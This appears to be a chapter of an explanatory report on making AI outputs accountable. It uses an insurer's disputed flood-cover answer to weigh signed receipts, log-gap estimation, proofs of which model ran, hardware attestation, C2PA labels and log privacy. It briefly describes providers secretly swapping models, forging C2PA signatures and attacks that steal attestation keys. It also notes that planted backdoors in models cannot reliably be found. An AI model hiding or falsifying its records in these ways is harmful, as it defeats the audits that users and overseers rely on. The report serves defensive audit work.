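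### How a receipt would settle the flood dispute

The strongest version of this idea is for the customer to keep a receipt. In Sello, Figuera's system for AI agents, an outside service signs each receipt. That service is well suited to keep a second record because it was present at the event and is independent of the agent and the agent's operator.

Receipts take little time and storage. In Figuera's tests, a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create, not counting the time to send it to a public log, and 467 bytes to store. The agent's owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

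In the flood dispute, the insurer's assistant is the service and the customer is the one who needs the receipt. It could work as follows:

1. On 3 March the insurer's server sends its answer with a signed receipt. The receipt contains the hash of the question, the hash of the answer, the conversation number and the time.
2. The customer's browser or app computes the hash of the answer on the screen, compares it with the receipt, and saves both the text and the receipt.
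3. The app gets a timestamp for the receipt from an outside authority.
4. In September the customer gives the text and the receipt to the tribunal. Anyone can compute the hash of the text and check the signature against the insurer's published key.

If the signed text includes "covered", the insurer's signed statement contradicts its log. The tribunal no longer has to choose between a screenshot and a database row. The customer's evidence doesn't depend on the log, so it works whether the insurer changed the entry or never stored one. The insurer could still argue that someone stole its key and forged the signature, but the timestamp would rule out a theft after March as the explanation.

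The comparison in the second step is essential because the insurer's server could otherwise sign a receipt for an answer it never displayed. A browser is better suited to this job than an app the insurer supplies.

Receipts can also mislead in the customer's favour. Suppose the assistant corrected itself ten minutes later and told the customer that the policy didn't cover floods. The customer could show only the first receipt. The insurer would then need its own record of the correction, ideally with a signature from the customer's app to show that it arrived. If both sides keep records, each can produce an answer that the other leaves out.

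Beshane's receipts would add a link to the insurer's log. A customer who keeps a receipt can ask the operator for the matching entry and for proof that a signed checkpoint includes it. If the operator has neither, the receipt is evidence that an entry is missing from the log.

A receipt exists only if there was a second party to sign or receive it. An agent that deletes files on its own computer doesn't call any service, so nobody issues a receipt. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt to help the agent's operator. The only check Figuera suggests is to compare it with receipts from other services involved in the same task.

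If an agent's owner searches a public log and the log's operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten will pass their checks without revealing that the others are missing. To find them, the owner could download the whole log or search several logs that hold the same receipts. The operator could also sign a statement that the search results are complete, which would at least make it accountable if the statement were false.

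The largest obstacle, as with Sello, is that nobody has to issue receipts, and an insurer may not want to give every customer signed evidence that could be used against it. But receipts would also protect the insurer from customers who forge screenshots, which gets easier every year.

### Copies held by others

If the insurer rents its model from a provider, the provider may have its own copy of the answer, which the insurer can't alter. Dai and colleagues asked a model provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls from their 84 strict test runs, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. Using the provider's copies in place of the ledger gave the same results.

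The provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls from two harnesses that receive answers as the model writes them. The researchers also requested the copies from the strict test within 24 hours, whereas a customer whose house floods in September would need a copy from March. Some suppliers offer business customers terms under which the supplier keeps no copies. Storing copies for longer would help in disputes, but another company would then hold the customers' conversations.

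The supplier's copy would show whether the model wrote "covered", but not whether the insurer's website displayed it. A copy on the customer's side would cover that last step. The simplest method is for the insurer to email each customer a transcript when the conversation ends. The customer's email provider, which has no stake in the dispute, then holds a dated copy. This is weaker evidence than a signed receipt, but customers would need no new software.

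### Estimating what no log recorded

Sometimes nobody kept a complete record, but several incomplete ones exist. Theodoro tested whether these can be used to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from estimating the size of animal populations.

Suppose one log lists 80 actions by an agent, another lists 60, and 48 actions appear in both. The first log contains 48 of the 60 actions in the second, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the agent's actions, the agent took 100 in total. The two logs together list 92 different actions, so about 8 would be in neither.

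Theodoro tried this on a system that replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, with 316 to 353 actions in each run. Two kinds of log recorded each action, one on the agent's side and one on the receiving side. The programs that forwarded these logs crashed and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later, so both kinds lost entries at the same time. A third source, the final state of the files and data plus a list of what the agent had sent out, missed about 40% of the actions, mainly those the agent later undid or overwrote. On average, about 7% of actions were in none of the three.

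The method gives a range that should contain the true number of actions 95% of the time. It did so in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Its best estimate was typically within four actions of the true number. But Theodoro had planned 300 runs and set aside 23, mostly because the test laptop was slow to send some of the actions. If those 23 count as failures, the success rate is 269 out of 300, just under Theodoro's 90% target, so Theodoro describes the result on that basis as "not shown". The data were complete in 20 of the 23, and the range was right in 19 of those 20, but this was an analysis after the fact. The runs also reused the same recorded sessions, so they were not fully independent tests.

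Without the final state of the system, the two kinds of log gave a range that contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both kinds had lost the same entries, so they overlapped heavily and seemed much more complete than they were.

The method can also fail with no sign of it in the output. Theodoro removed entries from complete logs in various ways and counted how often the range was right.

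| How the records were incomplete | Range contained the true number |
|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time, with exact matching between logs | 95% |
| Matching by what the action did, in office tasks | 89% |
| Matching by what the action did, in computer administration tasks | 40% |
| Agent ran scripts, and no log listed the individual actions in them | 76% |
| Logs lost all the entries from a script together | 47% |
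| Logs lost 12 actions in a row | 56% |
| Loss a fifth higher for actions that leave no trace in the final state | 19% |

From these failures Theodoro derived six conditions for relying on the estimate:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If there is one, reading it is simpler and often more accurate.
2. The logs share an exact identifier for each action.
3. At least two logs list the individual actions on every route the agent can take, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
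4. One source is of a different kind from the others, such as the final state of the system.
5. That source shows the actions that the logs lost as often as it shows the rest.
6. The calculation widens its range to allow for entries lost in blocks.

Someone has to check these conditions by looking at how the system is built, because the estimate looks just as precise when they do not hold.

The fifth condition is the hardest to defend when an operator removes entries on purpose, because the operator would choose the actions that leave the fewest traces elsewhere, as in the last row of the table. Theodoro's live test did not include such an operator. The method is therefore better suited to an operator that wants to know how many entries its own logs are missing. An insurer could learn that its logs missed about 20 answers in March, but the estimate would not show whether the answer about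 flood damage was one of them.

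## Can a record prove which model produced an output?

A log can be complete and unaltered and still name the wrong model. Suppose the insurer's signed entry for 3 March reads "model X, asked Y, answered Z". The signature shows the insurer made this statement, but the insurer's software filled in the model's name and could have filled in any other. Chueayen's receipts have a field for the model, but the draft lists "that the claimed model ran" among the things a valid receipt does not establish.

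Storing the entry on a blockchain doesn't prove which model produced the output. In a survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group, Allen and colleagues consider it a misconception that such records make AI trustworthy. Their example is a transaction recording that someone queried model X on input Y and got Z. The transaction alone doesn't prove that X ran on Y. Even if it did, they argue, knowing which model answered is little help in deciding whether to trust the answer.

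Allen and colleagues add that proof of execution is possible, but only with special hardware or computationally intensive cryptography. Another option is to run the model again.

### Paying for one model and getting another

The model's name matters partly because a provider can save money by using a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service, which passes requests to model providers, secretly swapping models to cut costs. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists other ways to save, such as storing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer digits, dropping the early part of a long conversation, cutting the model's reasoning short or reusing an old answer to a similar question. The insurer could be a victim if it pays a supplier for model X and gets a weaker model that misreads policies.

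In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 combinations of commercial provider and model in summer 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models. In 11 of them, the answers followed a different pattern from those produced by Meta's released weights. The test couldn't show whether the provider had used another model, compressed the right one or changed its settings.

An outsider who sees only the text can still get some evidence of which model wrote it. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and computes how likely that model would have been to write each word the service returned. Substitution is harder to detect when the provider swaps models for only a few requests. If it diverts 1% of requests at random, an auditor who sends 100 test questions has a 37% chance of never receiving a response from the substitute.

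Honest providers also run the same model with different software and precision, so an auditor who compares them all with one reference copy will wrongly accuse some of them. *API-TAIL* therefore requires that the test flag any honest provider at most 10% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers relays, which resell access to other companies' models, and tries to estimate the share of requests that a relay diverts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a test should still work when the provider takes countermeasures. For example, a provider that recognised the test questions could send only those to the real model.

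All these tests measure a service over many answers, so a supplier that passed in March could still have used a substitute model to answer one customer's question about floods.

### Running the model again

If the log holds the full prompt and the exact model version, an investigator can run the model again and compare the answers. This works badly with most AI services.

Sampling can make a model give a different output when it is rerun on the same input. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so a rerun can repeat them if the log records the seed. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

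The second reason is rounding, which can change the answer even at temperature zero. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips add up millions of rounded numbers for each token, and the order can vary. The difference usually doesn't matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

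Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced much of the problem to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the chip carries out the sums. The answer about flood damage could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service. The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

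The lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds for 1,000 requests instead of 26.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) went further and replaced the model's rounded decimals with whole numbers and fixed rules for every rounding step. With 32 requests at a time, this version wrote text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version, but took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. It was also less accurate, picking the same most likely token as the original model only 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

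Most services don't offer exact repeatability, so researchers have built checks that tolerate small differences. An ordinary hash wouldn't work because the smallest rounding difference changes it completely. With *TOPLOC*, the provider instead stores a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the model's internal values do. A checker with the same model recomputes those values and accepts a close match. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in the researchers' tests it caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *DiFR* (2025) also covers checks that reuse the original seed, so that an honest rerun should reproduce nearly every token.

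The checker needs the weights, the complete prompt and, for some methods, the seed. Song points out that customers of a company that keeps its model private have none of these. The company could do the rerun, but it may have reasons to prefer one result, and it may have withdrawn the model by the time of the hearing.

Without the original seed, a rerun shows only what the model might have said. Suppose the insurer asks model X the customer's question 1,000 times in September, and the model answers "covered" 20 times. The screenshot is then plausible, but the insurer's log might still be right. The seed also has to be recorded in March, because an insurer that could pick one in September would need only a few tries to find a seed that gives "not covered". In Solberg's design, the seed depends on a random number supplied by the customer's side, so the insurer can't choose it alone.

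### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or change. This is called a trusted execution environment. The processor can also sign attestations of the software running there, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and an operator could use them to tie an answer to a model:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the software in it to get its measurement.
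2. The software loads the model file and checks its hash against a value built into the software, so that it can't run a different model.
3. After each answer, the software hashes the question, the answer and a random number from the customer, and passes the result to the processor.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and this hash. The signing key traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
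5. The customer's lawyer checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the published software.

Getting a new report for every answer would be slow, so the software can create a signing key inside the protected area, get one report that authenticates the key, and sign each answer with it. Chueayen points to a separate Internet-Draft by Tsyrulnikov for receipts that combine the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and the hardware's attestation.

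*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of such hardware as practical, while cryptographic proofs can require orders of magnitude more work than the original computation. However, Song notes that the hardware method depends on particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Everyone who relies on the report has to trust the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists what users have to trust, including AMD, its firmware and an elliptic-curve signature method. That method uses a 384-bit curve, which is larger than the ones Valsorda suspects, but Prince's broader advice still covers it.

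The primer also warns that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. If the insurer's published software contained a line that changed "covered" to "not covered" before storing the answer, the report would still be valid, and someone would have to read the software to find that line.

The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In 2025, researchers disclosed two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the same flaw. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. An attacker who watches or redirects the traffic can use these repetitions to work out secrets. Fixing the flaw requires new hardware.

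The secrets can include the keys that sign attestation reports. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, and someone with a stolen key can forge reports for software that never ran. A report timestamped in March cannot have been forged with a key stolen later, as is true for other stolen keys.

Both attacks require access to the machine. *Attestable Audit* recommends hosting it with a party that has no reason to cheat, such as a cloud company with guarded data centres. However, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation report contains no evidence of where the machine is. It proposes matching the report with a second statement signed by the cloud provider, so that the customer can confirm that the software ran on that provider's hardware. The customer then has to trust the cloud company as well as the chip's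 manufacturer.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trusting a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights as a hash fixes a text. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that this model, given this prompt and this seed, yields this output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the provider can keep the weights secret.

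Checking the proof is cheaper than redoing the work because of a trick with random numbers. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, by lists of numbers. Suppose a server claims that multiplying the table with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) by the list (5, 6) gives (16, 39). The checker picks two random numbers, 7 and 2, and combines the rows:

- 7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (20, 15)
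- From the combined row: 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190
- From the server's answer: 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190

The two results agree. If the server had sent (16, 40), the last line would give 192 and expose the error. A server that knew the random numbers in advance could cheat by sending (18, 32), which is wrong but also gives 190. The random numbers therefore have to be chosen after the server has committed to its answer. Many proof systems compute them from a hash of everything the server has committed to.

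This saves nothing for a single multiplication, because combining the rows takes as much work as the multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues do most of that work in advance, since the weights don't depend on the question. They also use an error-correcting code, which spreads any mistake over many positions, so the checker only has to look at a few of them. In their system, the server does the multiplications, and the customer's computer checks them and does the remaining steps. A laptop could use a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights this way, at 7 to 15 tokens per second, with almost no extra work for the server. The weights must be public, because the customer's computer uses data derived from them.

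Proofs that hide the weights take much more computation. The best-known system is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open source in November 2026. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token for a given text. The table shows proving times for several systems, but they ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | Weights (billions) | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof system | Reported by |
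|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 | 16 tokens | 526 s, on a CPU | DeepProve | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | One inference | 388 s | zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13 | One pass through the model | 803 s, plus 986 s to commit | zkLLM | *DiFR* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Sable | Solberg |
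| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | Sable | Solberg |
| Llama 4 | 400 | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | FlashProve | Merbaum and colleagues |

Proving has become much faster. Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, a system from 2024. But proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own engine takes to compute them. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard server takes to read the prompt.

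Proving outputs costs a small service a modest amount. Solberg puts the cost for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000 such answers would cost the insurer $640. The insurer could instead prove only the answers that customers dispute, provided that it had kept the prompts and seeds and had already been using Sable's whole-number version of the model in March. If a customer had used a slightly different version, the proof would not apply to it.

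FlashProve, one of the two newest systems, hides the model's weights, and its proofs take up about 19 megabytes. Sable, the other, produces a proof of about 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, which takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable's proofs also leak information, and a recipient could reconstruct the weights after receiving about 19,000 of them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditors of openly published models.

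In the flood dispute, the choice of seed matters more than the size of the proof. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a truncated answer would pass as a complete one. If the assistant sampled its words at random, the insurer might be able to find two seeds that lead to opposite answers, each with a valid proof. Sable's proof covers the seed, every token and the point where the answer stops, so a seed fixed in March allows only one answer to a given prompt.

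### Checking only part of the work

Song's FlashProve-Next reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation. The provider runs its usual software, records the internal values and commits to them. A hash of the commitment determines which parts to prove. Each chosen part must be correct to within normal rounding error.

If at least half of the computation is wrong, a random sample misses the problem at most half the time, and the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times to get a lucky set of samples would still have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. Song needs 691 samples to catch a provider that cheats on only a tenth of the work. The design uses three such sets of samples, covering different kinds of work.

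This method works well for detecting substituted models, because a provider that uses a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong. It doesn't suit the flood dispute, because at Song's default setting a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. Adding the word "not" changes one token, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Song has demonstrated full proofs mainly on small models, and one for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about seven and a half minutes.

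*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an even faster approach. Committing to all the internal values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to make a zkLLM proof. But the checker relies on experiments showing that different models produce distinguishable internal values, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

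### A proven answer can still be wrong

Even if the insurer could prove that model X wrote "covered" in reply to the exact prompt in the log, the customer's policy might still exclude floods. The proof would show only that the model's computation was carried out correctly, and a model can misread a policy without any error in that computation.

The proof also doesn't show that the prompt was genuine. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover a single run of the model, so a provider could invent the results of the tools it uses. If the insurer rewrote its standing instructions in September and proved an answer based on the new ones, that proof would also be valid. Song's design guards against this by including the hidden instructions in the published commitment, but a customer would have to know which commitment applied in March.

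The proof also doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. An investigator could change one part of the prompt at a time and see when the answer changes, which may point to a misleading instruction. A cause in the training is harder to find. Allen and colleagues note that even complete knowledge of the training data isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. They also note that nobody has a generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training, even with full access to the weights.

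## How do these records differ from C2PA labels attached to content?

A log stays with the operator, so it helps only people who know which operator to ask. Someone who finds a picture online may not know which AI system made it, or whether one did. A provenance label is meant to help that person by travelling inside the file. The leading format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

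The insurer in the flood case has this problem too. In September the customer sends photographs of a ruined kitchen with the claim. The insurer has no record of how the photographs were made, and an image generator could have produced them in seconds.

### How a file gets its label

C2PA calls a label a manifest. In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) describes how a camera, an editing program or an AI service creates one:

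1. The device or program writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They can say when and how it was made, with which tool, what edits followed and whether an AI system did any of the work.
2. It hashes the file and stores the hash as another assertion, which ties the manifest to this exact file. The hash leaves out the manifest itself and sometimes other metadata.
3. It lists the assertions and their hashes in a claim. The claim separates statements that the signer stands behind from those that came from elsewhere, such as a caption that somebody typed.
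4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
5. If possible, it gets a timestamp for the signature from a timestamp authority. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.
6. It usually stores the manifest inside the file.

When a program that supports C2PA edits the picture, it adds a new manifest and should keep the old one. It also has to check the old manifest and record the result, because anyone who checks the picture later won't have the original file. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, no manifest records the crop. In its plain-language explainer, C2PA says that whoever signs the next manifest implicitly vouches for the crop as well.

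### What a checker reports

Validators, the programs that check manifests, compare the file with its hash and place the manifest in one of three states. Each state includes the requirements of the one before it.

| State | What it requires | What it would tell the insurer about a kitchen photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the format's rules | Nothing about who made the photograph |
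| Valid | The signature matches, and the validator has no sign that the certificate had expired or that its issuer had revoked it | Whoever held a certain key signed this manifest |
| Trusted | The certificate traces back to an authority on the validator's trust list | The signer is one that the list recognises, such as a camera maker |

C2PA maintains a trust list for signers and a separate one for timestamp authorities, and validators can let users add entries of their own.

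Even a picture with a "trusted" C2PA label can be false, because a valid signature can cover false statements, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out.

### The camera that signed an AI picture

In September 2025 Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign pictures it had not taken, using a flaw in the mode that combines multiple exposures into one picture. He first used it to sign a photograph from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate. He then generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and inserted it into a file from the second camera. The first camera combined that file with a new exposure and gave the result a genuine signature. The pug was an exact digital copy of the AI image, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems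 Alone* (2025).

Nikon suspended its signing service, but this only stopped more users from installing certificates. It then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). Revocation works only if validators check for it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on an AI picture as valid, while another validator called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

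C2PA makes revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. It allows a validator to look up one certificate at a time but rules out downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which it considers too large and slow. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the lists would protect privacy better, and that skipping the check lets attackers keep using stolen keys.

They found other weaknesses in the specification and the products built on it:

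- The signature doesn't cover the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. An honest authority would only issue a later date, so this could make an old picture look recent but not the reverse.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location out of the hashed part of the file. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
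- An image from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.
- C2PA runs a programme that certifies products, but it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine their source code.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, adopted none. Better rules and validators could fix most of these faults. The Nikon flaw is harder to guard against, because even a perfect validator would have accepted the pug image before the flaw's discovery.

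The doubts about cryptography that arose in December 2026 also apply to C2PA's signatures. Every signing method that version 2.3 allows uses RSA or elliptic curves, and Prince told people to assume the warning covers both. C2PA's explainer describes post-quantum signatures as something for the future. Anyone who learned to forge the current signatures could sign a picture in any camera maker's name.

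### How labels get lost and found

Anyone can remove a manifest, and people often do so by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip it out. An attacker can also replace a manifest with one that contains different statements.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository, where it can be looked up from the picture itself using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark hides a short identifier in the picture, usually by changing its pixels very slightly. The fingerprint is computed from what the picture looks like, so near-copies have matching or similar fingerprints. If someone posts a screenshot of a labelled picture, a checker can read the watermark or compute the fingerprint and use it to find the original manifest in the repository.

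The screenshot won't match the hash in that manifest because it is a different file, so the checker learns only that the two pictures are related and has to compare them to see what changed. C2PA doesn't allow a watermark or fingerprint to replace the hash, and *Authenticated Contradictions* warns that attackers can craft a picture that matches the fingerprint or watermark of somebody else's picture and so inherits that picture's history.

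A watermark and a signed manifest can disagree. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), such a conflict gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate, while a missing label leaves the picture's origin unresolved.

### How often do viewers see a label?

*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts as AI-generated, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Most of the platforms had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, or 33%.

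The platforms often looked for labels in different formats. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA manifest format, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta's tool instead put a tag in the picture's ordinary metadata. LinkedIn read manifests but not the tag, while Instagram apparently read the tag but not manifests.

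These audits counted the labels that viewers could see, so they don't show how often manifests survive an upload. A platform could keep the manifest in the file and display no label.

Most pictures never had a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a regular check of images, which found manifests in 15 of 6,845 (0.22%) on 1 July 2026. An insurer that treated a missing label as a sign of fraud would suspect nearly every photograph its customers sent. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust unlabelled media, and adds that people should not judge a file by its label alone.

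### Labels for text

C2PA began with pictures, video and sound, and also supports PDF and common Office files, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Most answers from AI assistants are plain text, which has no hidden compartment for a manifest. Version 2.4 offers three ways around this, all of which are available in Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*:

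- For plain text, the software turns each byte of the manifest into an invisible character and adds the characters to the end of the text.
- For program code and similar files, it puts the manifest, or a link to it, in a comment.
- For web pages, it puts the manifest or a link in the page's header.

With the first method, a manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to a one-sentence answer about flood damage. Encypher, a company that sells related services, says the characters survive copying and pasting. But copying only the first half of an answer leaves the manifest behind, and copying only the second half includes a manifest whose hash no longer matches the text.

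Some of the people who maintain Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, have criticized the method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, write that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules. These characters exist to select between variants of the character before them. They accept that the method is unlikely to disrupt text searches, but a Unicode committee had already agreed in principle that invisible characters are a poor way to carry metadata.

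An operator can also leave the text unchanged and store the manifest in an external repository. Someone then has to match the text to its manifest, and a short answer such as "Yes, that is covered" could match thousands of manifests.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California both began to require marks on AI-generated content in August 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that others can detect that AI made the content. It also requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

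These duties have applied since 2 August. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). In June the European Commission published a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which explains how to comply. The law firm Reed Smith describes the code as formally adequate in *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. While experts were still drafting the code, Constable and Hadley wrote that Microsoft would argue for leaving plain text out of Article 50's enforcement. The final code's section for providers does cover text.

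California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Since 2 August, providers of these systems have had to put hidden marks in their output, let users add a visible mark, and offer a public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that these duties cover images, video and audio but not text, and that lawmakers are already considering changes.

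From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must give users the option of a hidden mark. The platform rule refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA is the obvious candidate, although Golaszewski and colleagues note that it is an industry specification, not an international standard.

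### Would a label have helped the customer?

The minimum mark that EU law requires would not have settled the flood dispute, because it would show only that an AI system wrote the answer, and both sides already agree on that.

The insurer's server could have attached a full C2PA manifest to the answer of 3 March, with a hash of the text, the insurer's signature and a timestamp. If the customer had pasted the answer into an email that day, including the invisible characters that carry the manifest, the email would have contained the insurer's signed statement of the wording. But the customer took a screenshot, which doesn't preserve the invisible characters.

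The manifest would also have to identify the question. Otherwise, if the assistant had replied "Yes, that is covered" to a question about burst pipes, the customer could present the signed answer as a reply to one about floods. C2PA lets signers add custom assertions, so the insurer could include a hash of the question and the conversation number.

A label would be more useful for the kitchen photographs, since the insurer has to judge files it didn't make. A trusted manifest from a camera maker would be some evidence that a photograph is genuine, while a manifest from an image generator would be good evidence that it isn't.

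| | Label | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file, wherever the file goes | With the operator |
| Whom it helps | A stranger who has the file but doesn't know its history | An investigator reconstructing what a system did |
| What it covers | One file and its edits | Every event that the operator recorded, including prompts |
| How it gets lost | Screenshots, uploads or deliberate removal | Crashes, deletion or a failure to record |
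| What a missing one means | Nothing by itself | Possible concealment, if other evidence shows that the event happened |

A label on the flood answer would not explain why the assistant got it wrong, because only the insurer's log would contain the instructions and policy documents the assistant had read. But the log can't help someone who finds an AI-made picture and doesn't know which company to ask. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends using manifests in addition to logs, watermarks and contracts.

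An operator can also connect the two records by storing each manifest's hash in the log entry for the request that produced the file. Suppose someone uses an image service to make a fake photograph of a neighbour, and the neighbour finds it online with its manifest intact or recovers the manifest through the watermark. The service could then use the hash to look up the request and the account behind it. Anyone with access to the log could do the same for every picture the service had made, including harmless ones that their creators meant to publish anonymously.

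## How can outputs be logged without exposing the people in them?

A log that stores prompts word for word also stores the private details people include in them. A customer asking about flood cover might explain that the bedroom is on the ground floor because her husband has had a stroke. The log entry then contains medical information about a man who has never used the assistant and doesn't know the entry exists. Other people ask about a divorce, a debt or a criminal charge.

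The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it or, in many cases, when the person asks. But a tamper-evident log is most useful when the operator records everything, keeps it for years and can't remove an entry without leaving a trace.

Timestamp authorities and witnesses can work from hashes alone, without receiving the text. But this protects the people in the text only if the hash hides it, and a bare hash often doesn't.

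### Guessing what a hash stands for

SHA-256 can't be reversed, but anyone who has the hash of an output can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the results. In the flood dispute, the answer has two likely values, so someone could hash "covered" and "not covered" and see which one matches. A real assistant would reply in a longer sentence, but if it uses standard wording, a curious person could ask it the same question and collect the variants to test.

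Account numbers and dates of birth aren't much safer. A nine-digit ID number has a billion possible values, and one graphics card can try them all in about a second. The deliberately slow hash functions that websites use to protect passwords would help a little. If each guess took a tenth of a second, one machine would need about three years for a billion guesses, but only a fifth of a second for the two guesses in the flood dispute.

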